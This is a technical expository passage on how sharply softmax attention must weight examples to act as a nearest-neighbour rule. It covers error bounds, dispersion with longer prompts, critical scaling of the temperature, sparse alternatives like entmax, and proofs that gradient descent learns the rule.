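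With two examples, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction on the positive side is exactly tanh(βγ/2), which rises from 0 at the border towards 1. In the earlier prompt, the examples are at 10° and 30° and the border is at 20°. At β = 50, the prediction's magnitude stays below 0.9 within about 10° of the border, which covers nearly the whole stretch between the examples. At β = 500, this zone shrinks to about 1° on either side. The prediction's sign matches the nearest example's label everywhere except on the border, but its value is a blend of the two labels throughout the zone.

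So no single β guarantees a small error on every prompt if inputs can vary continuously. But Yang and colleagues point out that a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many inputs of a given length, so there is a smallest non-zero gap, though it may be tiny, and some β makes the weights sharp enough for all of these inputs.

For continuous inputs, Li and colleagues instead bound the average error by splitting prompts into those with a gap of at least γ and the rest. The squared error is at most (2Rm · exp(−βγ))² on the first group and at most 4R² on the second, so the average is small if the second group is rare and β is large enough to make the first bound small. They state the separation as a difference δ = 2γ in squared distance, which makes the exponent −βδ/2. One line of their proof omits the factor of one half, which changes a constant but not the form of the result.

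Another option is to consider only well-separated prompts. Wu and Cao define a class of prompts on the unit sphere in which any two examples' distances from the query differ by at least a fixed amount Δ. The score gap is then at least Δ²/2, so one finite β works for the nearest-neighbour rule on all such prompts of a given length. Wu and Cao prove that this does not extend to a majority vote of the K nearest examples. For any odd K above 1, with at least K + 2 examples and a small enough Δ, no single softmax layer with fixed finite matrices can answer every prompt in the class correctly in one step. A majority vote needs equal weight on the K nearest examples and none on the others, whereas softmax gives every example some weight and closer ones more.

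Errors in the scores also reduce the gap. A lemma in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (2026) covers the case where each score is off by up to r. The usable gap is then γ − 2r, because the top score may be r too low and a competitor's r too high. If γ is 0.05 and the scores are accurate to 0.01, the usable gap is 0.03, and the β required for an error of 0.01 rises from 184 to 307. If r reaches 0.025, the guarantee no longer holds, because the wrong example could tie with the nearest one or score higher.

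### When the query attends to itself

The bound assumes that all the weight goes to the labelled examples. If the softmax also includes the query's own token, which has a placeholder zero as its label, the prediction keeps its sign but is multiplied by 1 − w_q, where w_q is that token's weight.

Raising β cannot fix this, because the query's token has the top score. In the four-example prompt, it scores 1 and the nearest example 0.985:

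| β | Prediction without the query's token | Prediction with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

As β increases, the prediction improves at first because the nearest example gains weight relative to the others. It peaks at about 0.38 near β = 25, then falls towards zero as the query's token gains weight relative to the nearest example, until in the limit the layer copies the placeholder.

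Li and colleagues account for this with a second term in their bound. The token's zero is at most R away from the nearest label, so it adds at most R · w_q to the error. If a mask subtracts an amount μ from the token's score after scaling by β, the added error is at most

R · exp(β(1 − s_{i*}) − μ).

The mask μ must therefore grow with β. In the worst case, the query is directly opposite its nearest example and s_{i*} = −1, so a μ somewhat larger than 2β is always enough. Leaving the query's token out of the softmax is equivalent to an infinite μ and removes the term.

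The same problem arises in practical transformers. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, use the same matrix for queries and keys, so a token's inner product with itself is almost always the largest. They therefore let a token attend to itself only when no other token is available. *Bird-Eye Transformers for Text Generation Models* (2022) argues for masking each token's attention to itself in ordinary text models too, because the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, already preserves the current token's information. Typical transformers let a token attend to itself, but they have separate query and key matrices, so training can give the token a low score for its own key, and its attention to itself need not dominate.

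### Why high dimension shrinks the gap

In high dimension, randomly placed examples tend to be almost equally far from a query. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a general version of this. For a fixed number of points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to one as the dimension grows, provided the variance of the distances becomes negligible relative to the square of their mean. Independent coordinates satisfy this condition, because a squared distance is then a sum of many independent terms, and the fluctuations of such a sum grow more slowly than its total. The condition can also hold without independence, and the paper includes an example in which all the coordinates are correlated.

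The effect appears even in fairly low dimensions. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension. In ten dimensions that ratio was about a million times smaller, and in 20 dimensions it was only 4.

For vectors of length one, γ goes to zero as the distances converge. The inner product of two random unit vectors has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so the scores get closer to zero as d grows. With 100 random examples, the top two scores differ on average by roughly 0.04 in 64 dimensions and 0.01 in 1,024. If 50 of the examples, including the runner-up, have the wrong label, an error of 0.01 requires a β of about 230 for the first gap and 920 for the second.

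The ratio of distances does not determine γ when the vectors' lengths also change. If each coordinate has variance one, the standard division by √d keeps the typical gap about the same in every dimension, even as the relative differences in distance shrink. But for 100 random examples, the top two scaled scores differ by only about 0.36 on average, and a gap of that size gives the nearest example just 1.4 times the weight of the runner-up.

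The nearest example can still be the right one when the contrast is low. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes noisy data in which the relative contrast tends to zero, yet a point's nearest neighbour is still very probably its true one. A nearest-neighbour search would succeed on such data because it uses only the order of the distances. Softmax attention also depends on the size of the gaps between them, so it may need a very large β to make use of a correct ranking.

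Real inputs rarely fill the whole space at random. When Beyer and colleagues generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast stayed about as high as in one or two dimensions. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) ask why search works so well on the high-dimensional vectors that neural networks produce. They use a converse of the 1999 theorem, in which Durrant and Kabán (2009) proved that, with enough points, the contrast persists if the relative variance of the distances does not shrink to zero. A network that places related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart can maintain this variance in any dimension.

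Softmax attention works especially well when the examples form clusters. If a query falls inside a cluster, the points in that cluster become nearly equidistant from it as the dimension grows, while the other clusters remain clearly farther away. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a search should then return the whole cluster, because finding its nearest member means little. Softmax attention at moderate sharpness does something similar by spreading its weight over the cluster. If all the examples in the cluster share a label, γ is the gap to the nearest cluster with a different label, and the prediction can match the nearest example's label even though no single example has much weight. If the query falls outside every cluster, its distances to the clusters may be nearly equal, and γ is then small again.

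## How sharp must attention be as examples are added?

Suppose the nearest example scores 0.5 higher than each of the other n − 1 examples, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is then

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−0.5β)).

At β = 10, a single competitor has less than 1% of the winner's weight, but many competitors together can outweigh it:

| Examples (n) | Winner's weight at β = 10 | β needed for a weight of 0.9 |
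|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 18.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 22.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 32.0 |

This spreading of weight at a fixed β is called dispersion. If all the other examples have the opposite label to the nearest one, the prediction takes the wrong sign once there are more than 148 of them. To keep the nearest example's weight at 0.9, β must equal 2 ln(9(n − 1)), so every hundredfold increase in n adds about 9.2 to β.

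The error bound for a prompt of fixed size contains the same logarithm, but it assumes a given score gap. If new examples are closer to the query, they can shrink that gap, and β may then have to grow much faster than log n.

### Bounded scores must disperse

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result. Suppose the scores of all n examples lie between two fixed limits that are S apart. The largest possible exponential is then exp(βS) times the smallest, so every weight lies between exp(−βS)/n and exp(βS)/n. At a fixed β, every weight, including the nearest example's, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

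Veličković and colleagues extend this to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary. Each layer maps bounded inputs to bounded outputs, so the queries and keys stay within fixed limits however long the input is. Every softmax head that attends to the whole input must therefore eventually spread out its attention as the input grows. They trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at those sizes but became more spread out as they kept doubling the set.

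How soon this happens depends heavily on the spread of scores, S. When Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to the language model Gemma 2B, the spread in its heads ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 and averaged 5.7. At that length, a head with the average spread can give one token at most about 7% of its weight. With a spread of 14.8, one token could in principle receive half the weight among 2.6 million tokens. Dispersion is inevitable at a fixed β, but we can't tell from the theorem alone whether it matters at a given prompt length.

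### Counting the close competitors

Hayase and Karakida replace the single gap of the opening example with a count of competitors at every gap. Let N_n(t) be the number of examples whose score is within t of the top score, including the top example itself. Their critical scale is

Λ_n = sup over t > 0 of ln N_n(t) / t,

where "sup" means the largest value the ratio reaches. Equivalently, Λ_n is the smallest rate for which N_n(t) ≤ exp(Λ_n t) at every t.

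In the opening example, N_n(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = 0.5, so Λ_n is 2 ln n, which is 9.2 for 100 examples and 18.4 for 10,000. At β = Λ_n, the winner has about half the weight. For the earlier prompt with four examples on a circle, the three candidates for Λ_n are ln(2)/0.119, ln(3)/0.485 and ln(4)/1.485. The first is the largest, so Λ_n is 5.8 and depends only on the runner-up's gap of 0.119.

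They prove in their main theorem that, as the number of examples n grows, all the weight gathers on the top example if β becomes much larger than Λ_n. If β becomes much smaller than Λ_n, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero.

The proof starts from Z, the sum of exp(−β × gap) over all the examples. The top example has a gap of zero and contributes 1, so its weight is 1/Z. Each term exp(−βg) equals β times the integral of exp(−βt) from g to infinity, and adding these up gives

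Z = β ∫₀^∞ exp(−βt) N_n(t) dt.

When β > Λ_n, replacing N_n(t) with its upper bound exp(Λ_n t) in the integral gives Z ≤ β/(β − Λ_n), so the top example's weight is at least 1 − Λ_n/β. A similar bound on the derivative of Z shows that the entropy of the weights (a measure of their spread) goes to zero as Λ_n/β does.

Suppose β is below Λ_n, and let Δ be the gap at which the ratio is largest. Then exp(Λ_n Δ) examples score within Δ of the top, and each contributes at least exp(−βΔ) to Z, so Z ≥ exp((Λ_n − β)Δ). The two largest weights differ by (1 − exp(−βη))/Z, where η is the runner-up's gap. Since η is at most Δ, the numerator is at most βΔ. When β is at most half of Λ_n, the difference is therefore at most 0.74 β/Λ_n.

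Both bounds hold at any prompt size, provided the top score is unique. At ten times Λ_n, the top example has at least 90% of the weight. At a tenth of Λ_n, the two largest weights differ by at most 0.074. (With an exact tie for first place, Λ_n is infinite.)

Below the scale, the weight doesn't always spread over the whole prompt. Hayase and Karakida construct a case with two nearly tied examples and all the others far behind, where the weights of the two tend to one half each and the rest tend to zero. Every weight tends to zero if the number of examples within Δ also grows without limit.

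We can adapt the argument to labels by counting only the top example and the examples whose labels differ from its label. This gives a scale Λ′ that is usually smaller. If all labels lie between −R and R and β is above Λ′, the same integral bounds the prediction's error by 2RΛ′/(β − Λ′).

When examples form clusters, singling out the nearest example can take a much larger scale than predicting its label. Hayase and Karakida analyse scores with one gap inside a block and a larger one outside it. Suppose 10,000 examples form clusters of ten, and the nearest example's score is 0.01 higher than the others in its cluster and 0.5 higher than all the rest. Singling out the nearest example then takes a scale of ln(10)/0.01, or about 230. If each cluster has a single label, predicting that label takes a scale of only ln(10,000)/0.5, or about 18.

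### Three scaling rules and one explanation

Before this work, researchers had proposed at least three rates of growth for β. Hayase and Karakida write them all as β proportional to (log n)^ξ, with ξ equal to 1/2, 1 or 2:

| Growth of β | Where it appears | Scores that give Λ_n this growth |
|---|---|---|
| √(log n) | Theories with Gaussian scores | The top score pulls away from the bulk, by about √(2 ln n) |
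| log n | Scalable softmax (SSMax) and the Qwen models | The competitors stay at a fixed gap |
| (log n)² | YaRN, a method for extending a model's context | The gap shrinks like 1/log n |

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves the middle rule for a simplified model in which every pair of tokens has the same inner product, so all the other tokens are at the same gap from any given token, as in the opening example. The transition occurs at β = log n. With much less scaling, all tokens collapse to a single direction, and with much more, they stop interacting.

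YaRN multiplies both the queries and the keys by 1 + 0.1 ln(n/n₀), where n₀ is the training length, so each score is multiplied by this factor squared, which gives YaRN its exponent of 2. The effect is modest at practical lengths, with β rising by 30% at four times the training length.

The rules are compatible because they assume different scores. Λ_n is the logarithm of a count, divided by a gap. Both the count and the gap can change with n. In the equal-gap model, we can obtain any exponent ξ by making the gap proportional to (log n)^(1−ξ).

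Hayase and Karakida tested this on two language models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its 8,192-token training window and multiplied its attention scores by (log n / log 8,192)^ξ. The model predicted best with ξ at about 2 to 2.5. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model from scratch, with a freely learned β for each position up to 1,024. The learned values grew with an exponent of about 0.4 to 0.5.

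They then estimated the growth of Λ_n from the attention scores alone:

| Model | Text | Context length | Best or learned ξ | ξ estimated from Λ_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Books | 16,384 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Books | 32,768 | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Scientific papers | 16,384 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Scientific papers | 32,768 | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT, 124M | SlimPajama | 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
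| GPT, 124M | OpenWebText | 1,024 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The GPT rows are for the end of training and use a fit to six lengths, which gives slightly lower exponents than the fit to all positions from 64 up.)

The estimates fall on the correct side of 1 in every row, which is good evidence that the scores determine the best rate. They are weaker evidence for any particular exponent, because log n changes little over these ranges. At 32,768 tokens, exponents of 1, 2 and 2.5 multiply Qwen's scores by 1.15, 1.33 and 1.43. The GPT result also comes from only one training run per dataset.

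Attention at the critical scale is also less sharp than the nearest-neighbour rule requires. When Hayase and Karakida set β equal to Λ_n for individual queries in Qwen, the median largest weight was 0.40 to 0.45. At four times Λ_n, it was about 0.96. A schedule that keeps β at the critical scale therefore still averages over labels, with one weighted well above the others. Copying a single label takes a β several times higher.

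### Random examples on a sphere

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed query and examples distributed uniformly on a sphere, the critical β grows like n^(2/(d−1)). Even a β that grows like (log n)² is therefore eventually too small.

Informally, they count the examples within about one bandwidth of the query, a distance of 1/√β, because these compete for the weight. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions is (d − 1)-dimensional, so this region contains about n · β^(−(d−1)/2) examples. That number is around one when β is about n^(2/(d−1)).

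Bruno and colleagues then work out the limits in each regime:

- When β grows more slowly than n^(2/(d−1)), every individual weight goes to zero. If β still grows without limit, the output is an average over a shrinking neighbourhood that contains more and more examples.
- When β grows at exactly this rate, a few of the nearest examples keep substantial weights. The weights remain random, and none of them tends to one.
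- When β grows faster, the nearest example's weight tends to one.

The gaps between the highest few scores shrink like n^(−2/(d−1)). Λ_n is at least ln 2 divided by the first of these gaps, so it grows at least as fast as n^(2/(d−1)), which is the same power as before.

The table below shows how much the dimension matters. It lists the average gap between the top two scores, and the β at which a gap of that size gives the nearest example ten times the weight of the second nearest. These figures were calculated separately, from the exact distribution of the inner product between random unit vectors.

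| Examples | Average gap, d = 3 | β, d = 3 | Average gap, d = 11 | β, d = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 116 | 0.072 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 11,500 | 0.024 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000020 | 1,150,000 | 0.0091 | 253 |

In three dimensions the required β is proportional to n. In eleven dimensions it grows roughly like the fifth root of n, though slightly faster at these sizes because the sphere's curvature still matters.

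Suppose we choose β correctly for 100 examples and then increase it in proportion to log n, so that it doubles by 10,000 examples. In three dimensions, β reaches 233 when it should be 11,500, and the nearest example gets less than 5% of the weight. In eleven dimensions, β reaches 64 when it should be 96, and a gap of average size gives a weight ratio of 4.7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Attention therefore blends examples in both cases, but much less in eleven dimensions.

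In high dimensions the power law hardly matters for real prompts. For d = 64 the exponent is only 0.03, and the law describes the growth of the required β only when there are far more examples than any real prompt contains. At ordinary sizes the scores behave much like Gaussian draws. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises the required β by roughly half, so a schedule that doubles β is more than enough.

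Bruno and colleagues show that if the examples lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface through the query, the surface's dimension determines the exponent, rather than the number of coordinates. The d = 3 column can therefore apply to vectors with thousands of coordinates if the inputs vary in only two independent ways.

Blending the labels of near neighbours can predict worse than using the nearest neighbour alone, depending on how quickly the labels change between them. When the labels are noisy, blending may well predict better.

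### Changing β with the prompt

The simplest remedy is to increase β with the number of examples. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tests this on tables of cards in which pairs compete for attention. In its tests, a temperature tuned for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, and one tuned for 32 failed at 256 and above. A temperature adjusted to the logarithm of the number of competing pairs gave the right answer at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

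SSMax multiplies the scores by s · log n, where each head learns its own s. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dispersion as the reason language models fail to find a document in a growing collection, and studies SSMax as a remedy.

A logarithm doesn't suit every head, however. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) let each head of a 120-million-parameter language model learn its own scale at each position. The heads learned very different curves, and a constant plus a multiple of log n fitted many of them poorly. Raising log n to a learned power gave a consistently better fit.

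The critical scale also differs between queries in the same prompt. A query in a crowded region needs a larger β than one with a single close neighbour, but a function of n alone gives both the same β. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts labels for table rows, using labelled rows in its input as in-context examples. The model multiplies each coordinate of the query vector by a learned function of log n and by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the query, so the scaling can differ between queries.

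A test of this used one "anchor" example of its own class among four clusters of negative examples. The 20 test points were all close to the anchor, and the models had trained on datasets of 1,024 rows. As the number of negatives grew to 15,000, the model with ordinary softmax lost accuracy and its attention spread out. SSMax helped, but its accuracy fell substantially at the largest sizes, while the query-dependent version stayed at 100%. In a broader comparison on real datasets, the model with query-dependent scaling beat the same model without it about 64% of the time.

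The region that the model assigned to the anchor's class shrank in all three versions. It would also shrink somewhat under the nearest-neighbour rule, because new negatives can fall closer to the anchor and cut into its cell. The test therefore shows that the model still predicts the right label, but not that its border matches the rule's.

SSMax changes the scale of a query's scores but not their ranking. Qu and colleagues' method can scale a query's coordinates by different amounts, which changes the query's direction and possibly which example ranks first. Its success may therefore come partly from a better similarity measure, not just from a larger β.

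### Weights that reach zero

Dispersion happens because softmax gives every example some weight. Entmax, a family of alternatives to softmax, gives exactly zero to examples whose scores are too low:

w_i = [(α − 1)βs_i − τ]₊^(1/(α−1)).

The bracket [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. The parameter α controls how readily weights become zero. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches softmax, and setting α = 2 gives sparsemax.

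In the opening example, entmax gives the nearest example all the weight once (α − 1) · β · 0.5 reaches 1. This happens at β = 2 for sparsemax and β = 4 for α = 1.5, whether there are 100 other examples or a million. Unlike softmax, entmax can reproduce the nearest-neighbour rule exactly at a finite β.

Vasylenko and colleagues prove more generally that adding an example leaves the existing entmax weights unchanged if its score is low enough. Their guarantee against full dispersion requires the number of examples with non-zero weight to grow more slowly than the prompt, as n raised to a power below one. Under that condition, the prediction can still blend more and more examples as the prompt grows.

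For random examples on a sphere in three dimensions, sparsemax gives non-zero weight to about √(n/β) of the n examples when that number is large. With β = 100, this is 10 examples out of 10,000 and 100 out of a million. With β fixed, the neighbourhood that sparsemax uses shrinks as the prompt grows, but not fast enough to leave only the nearest example.

Santos and colleagues match entmax to kernels of finite reach and attribute the narrowing to a bandwidth that adjusts to each query's scores. They also propose ReLUmax, which keeps every example whose score is within a fixed margin t of the top score. It keeps N_n(t) examples, so this number also grows as close competitors accumulate.

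Experiments suggest that zeros work best when combined with scaling. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. In associative recall, the model must find the key that matches a query and return its value, which is close to looking up a label. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Attention | Recall, 256 times longer | Recall, 1,024 times longer | Copying, 64 times longer |
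|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 85.5 |
| SSMax | 90.6 | 26.7 | 95.8 |
| Softmax over the top 32 scores | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Entmax, fixed scale | 66.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Entmax, learned scale | 99.0 | 95.3 | 86.6 |

Entmax with a fixed scale did worse than softmax at 256 times the training length. When its scale depended on the input and on a power of log n, entmax was by far the best method at recall, although SSMax was better at copying. Every method failed at sorting when inputs were eight times the training length.

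Santos and colleagues also found that sparse weights delay the decline but do not prevent it. In their recall test, entmax with α = 4/3 averaged 89% at 16 times the training length and 25% at 64 times. A Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest keys averaged 68% and 5% at the same lengths. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Keeping a fixed number of examples also suits ordinary text poorly. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures how many of the highest-weighted tokens a language model must keep for its prediction loss to stay within 5%. Across three models and two collections of text, making the context eight times longer multiplied that number by 4.1 to 6.6. Much of the attention in these models therefore combines many tokens, which a nearest-neighbour layer would not do.

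Setting the temperature to zero removes dispersion completely, because the top-scoring example always gets all the weight, but the prediction then depends entirely on which example scores highest. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes failures that remain at zero temperature because the scores are wrong in their last digits. Veličković and colleagues warn against the same change in a trained transformer. Sharp heads need large weight matrices, which encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the top score. At zero temperature, the correct item then has no influence on the prediction.

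## Does training produce the nearest-neighbour rule?

Gradient descent can produce the nearest-neighbour rule, at least when the nearest example's label is the right answer in every training prompt. In 2024, Li and colleagues proved that one softmax attention layer trained on such prompts reaches zero loss as β grows without limit. In October 2026, Wu and Cao proved a similar result without giving the layer the initial advantage it has in the earlier proof.

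### The training task

Li and colleagues draw each prompt's n inputs and query independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The labels are +1 or −1 and are uncorrelated with each other whatever the inputs are. In the simplest case, a coin flip decides each label. They train the layer to output the label of the example nearest the query, and the loss is half the mean squared difference between its prediction and that label.

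Because the labels are random, the other examples carry no information about the answer, and any weight on them adds noise. Averaged over the labels, the squared error for a given set of inputs is

(1 − w_{i*})² + Σ_{i≠i*} w_i².

The first term is the error from giving the nearest example too little weight, and the second is the noise from the other examples. Equal weights give a total error of 1 − 1/n, barely better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The error reaches zero only when the nearest example has all the weight, so training can always reduce it further by making attention sharper.

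The layer has a single trainable matrix, which merges W_Q and W_K. Li and colleagues freeze the value matrix, so the layer outputs a weighted average of labels from the start. They initialize every entry of the trainable matrix to zero except the self-mask, which starts at −σ and lowers the score of the query's own token.

Even this simple loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle stall. If β is fixed at zero and only the mask varies, the squared error is 1 when the mask is strongly negative, because all the weight goes to the query's token. It falls to 1 − 1/n when the mask is strongly positive and the layer averages the labels. The error is nearly flat at both extremes and falls in between, which is impossible for a convex function.

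### From a matrix to two numbers

The trainable matrix has (d + 2)² entries, or 324 when d is 16, but because of symmetry, we only need to track two numbers. Rotating all the inputs together changes neither their inner products nor their distribution. The update to the part of the matrix that compares inputs must therefore be the same in every direction, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Reversing the signs of all the labels or all the inputs reverses the updates to most other entries, so those updates average to zero.

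The matrix is therefore diagonal after any number of steps. Its first d diagonal entries all equal β, the entry for the label is zero, and the last entry is −μ, where μ is the self-mask. (Li and colleagues write ξ_1 for β and ξ_2 for μ.) Before the softmax, example i gets the score βq·x_i and the query's own token gets β − μ.

Symmetry thus determines which similarity the layer learns. Once β is positive, the layer ranks the examples correctly by distance, and training only has to increase β. The theorem requires n to be at least of order √d log d so that the first step makes β positive.

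### Why β keeps rising

Let s_i be the inner product of q and x_i, and let s̄ be the average score under the current weights, including the query's own token with its score of 1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes β by

(η/d) · E[(w_{i*} − Σ_i w_i²)(s_{i*} − s̄) + Σ_i w_i²(s_{i*} − s_i)].

The last sum is positive whenever a lower-scoring example has any weight. In the product before it, the first factor is never negative, because the nearest example has the largest weight of any example. The second factor is positive if the query's token has little weight, since s_{i*} then exceeds the average score. If that token has a lot of weight, its score of 1 can raise the average above s_{i*}, and the product then pushes β down.

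The mask changes by η · E[w_q(w_{i*} − Σ_i w_i²)], where w_q is the weight on the query's token. This is never negative, so the mask strengthens as long as the query's token has weight.

The table gives the expression inside the expectation for the earlier prompt, which has examples at 10°, 30°, 60° and 120°. The query's token is masked out. Larger values mean a stronger push towards a higher β.

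| β | Push, query at 0° (score gap 0.119) | Push, query at 19° (score gap 0.006) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.0071 |
| 20 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 50 | 0.0000016 | 0.0013 |

With the query at 0°, the nearest example has almost all the weight by β = 50, so there is almost no error left to correct. At 19°, the query is near the border between two cells, so the second-nearest example still has 42% of the weight and training pushes β up nearly 800 times as strongly. Late in training, β therefore rises mainly because of prompts in which two examples are almost equally close to the query.

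### How fast β grows

Li and colleagues first find a lower bound on how much each training step raises β. Scores of unit vectors differ by at most 2, so every example, even the farthest, has at least exp(−2β) times the nearest one's weight and keeps some influence on the gradient. They conclude that, while the mask is strong enough, each step raises β by at least a constant times exp(−6β). Over k steps, exp(6β) therefore grows at least in proportion to k, so β grows at least like (ln k)/6.

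The paper concludes that β and μ both grow like log k. For β, this is right if the gap between scores never gets small. With two examples whose scores always differ by γ, the push on β is about 2γ · exp(−2βγ), so β grows like (ln k)/(2γ).

But uniformly random inputs include arbitrarily close ties, which make β grow faster than log k. To bound each step from above, the proof replaces a varying gap with its average, using Jensen's inequality, which compares a function's average with its value at the average input. When β is large, the inequality mostly runs the other way, because rare near-ties contribute far more than an average prompt. Log k is therefore only a lower bound on β's growth.

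Suppose the query's token is fully masked and d is at least 3. At large β, the error is substantial only on prompts where the gap between the top two scores is around 1/β or less. The mean squared error is about 0.39p/β, where p is the probability density of that gap at zero. The slope of this error with respect to β is proportional to 1/β², so each training step adds an amount proportional to 1/β² to β, and β grows like the cube root of the number of steps k. Cutting the training error to a tenth therefore requires ten times the β and a thousand times as many steps.

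Li and colleagues use the faulty bound not only for the rate but also to show that β stays below 7/15 of μ, which keeps the query's token from dominating the attention weights as β rises. Their argument for convergence therefore has a gap, but their conclusion is probably right, because Wu and Cao prove convergence differently in a closely related setting.

### Agreement on new prompts

Li and colleagues state two theorems. Under the first, the training loss tends to zero if σ is large enough. The second covers prompts from a different distribution and requires only that the inputs have length one and the labels lie between −R and R, so the inputs may cluster and the labels may depend on them.

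The second theorem can be so general because the layer's behaviour after training depends only on β and μ. The earlier error bound, with its factor exp(−βγ), applies to any prompt of unit vectors, wherever the prompt came from. If β = c ln k, the factor becomes

exp(−cγ ln k) = k^(−cγ).

Logarithmic growth of β thus makes the error fall as a power of the number of steps, and a larger gap gives a larger power. In terms of the separation in squared distance, δ = 2γ, the theorem bounds the mean squared error, up to a constant factor, by

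R²n²k^(−cδ) + R² × (probability that a prompt is not separated by δ).

The bound holds for every δ, so we can choose the δ that makes it smallest. With a larger δ, the first term falls faster, but more prompts count as not separated.

If c is 2, going from a thousand steps to a million doubles β from 13.8 to 27.6. The factor k^(−cγ) then falls from 0.032 to 0.001 for a gap of 0.25, but only from 0.50 to 0.25 for a gap of 0.05.

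The proof guarantees only a much smaller value of c. Even with c = 1/6, halving the factor at a gap of 0.05 takes 2¹²⁰ times as many steps. The theorem therefore shows that the layer eventually agrees with the nearest-neighbour rule on separated prompts, but it gives no useful estimate of how many steps this takes. If β grows like the cube root of k and the mask grows at least as fast, the error on those prompts falls faster than any negative power of k.

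A corollary covers classification, where predictions are rounded to one of M numbered classes. On separated prompts, the predicted class is always correct after enough training steps. Li and colleagues state that the required number of steps is proportional to log(Mn)/δ, but their inequality implies that the logarithm of that number is proportional to log(Mn)/δ. The number of steps is therefore a power of Mn with an exponent proportional to 1/δ, so halving the separation δ squares the number of steps.

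### The experiments

Li and colleagues also trained layers under less restrictive conditions, starting from random Gaussian parameters instead of the special starting matrix. They used prompts of 16, 32 and 64 examples in 8 and 16 dimensions, with a training set of 10,000 prompts. They ran stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch, for 2,000 passes (roughly 157,000 steps) with 128 prompts per batch and a learning rate of 0.1.

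The training loss fell in these runs, though more slowly for larger n and d, so the starting mask and exact gradients don't seem essential for learning the rule. The random start matters most here, because it breaks the symmetry used in the proof to reduce the matrix to two numbers.

They then tested each layer on prompts with a separation of δ = 0.1, which the training prompts lack, and with labels drawn from a normal distribution instead of ±1. The test error fell much faster than the training loss, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the separation.

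However, the separation itself can explain little of the difference. In each test prompt, the query is placed exactly on a randomly chosen example, and any other example within a squared distance of 0.1 of the query is moved to the opposite side of the sphere. In eight dimensions, a random example has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lying that close to the query, so even with 64 examples, this step changes about 3 prompts in 1,000.

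The test is much easier when the query is placed exactly on one of the examples. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the average score gap between the nearest and second-nearest examples is about 0.41 for such a query, compared with 0.14 for a random one. Near-ties, which account for most of the error at large β, almost disappear.

The test is also easy because the self-mask doesn't need to grow with β. The nearest example has an inner product of 1 with the query, the same as the query's own token. The results support the theorem's claim about well-separated prompts, but random queries at a controlled distance from the border would have been a harder test.

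### Learning to ignore the query

Wu and Cao start training with the whole matrix at zero, so the layer has to learn the self-mask as well. Each token also carries a random position code, and the target includes the nearest example's code as well as its label. The layer therefore gets direct feedback about which example it should have chosen. Averaged over the labels, their loss for a given set of inputs is

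(1 − w_{i*})² + Σ_{i≠i*} w_i² + ½w_q².

The last term directly penalises weight on the query's token, so the mask is easier to learn than in the earlier setting. Symmetry again reduces the matrix to β and μ.

Part of the proof rules out the failure in which β grows but the mask does not. The query's token would then take all the attention weight, and the loss would approach 1.5. But the loss starts just below 1, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate never increases it, so it can't approach 1.5.

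During training, β and μ both provably grow without limit, and μ/β tends to 2. The query's token outweighs the nearest example when 1 − s_{i*} is greater than μ/β, and 1 − s_{i*} is always below 2. If the ratio is less than 2, the token still outweighs the nearest example in some prompts, and training on those prompts strengthens the mask by increasing μ. If the ratio is above 2, there are no such prompts, so μ almost stops growing while β continues to rise, and the ratio falls back toward 2.

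While the ratio stays above 2 by a fixed amount, each step raises β by at least a constant divided by β^d, which also makes β grow faster than log k. The exact limit of 2 matters little in practice, because a ratio between 1 and 2 fails only if every example has a negative inner product with the query. With 20 examples, this happens in about one prompt in a million.

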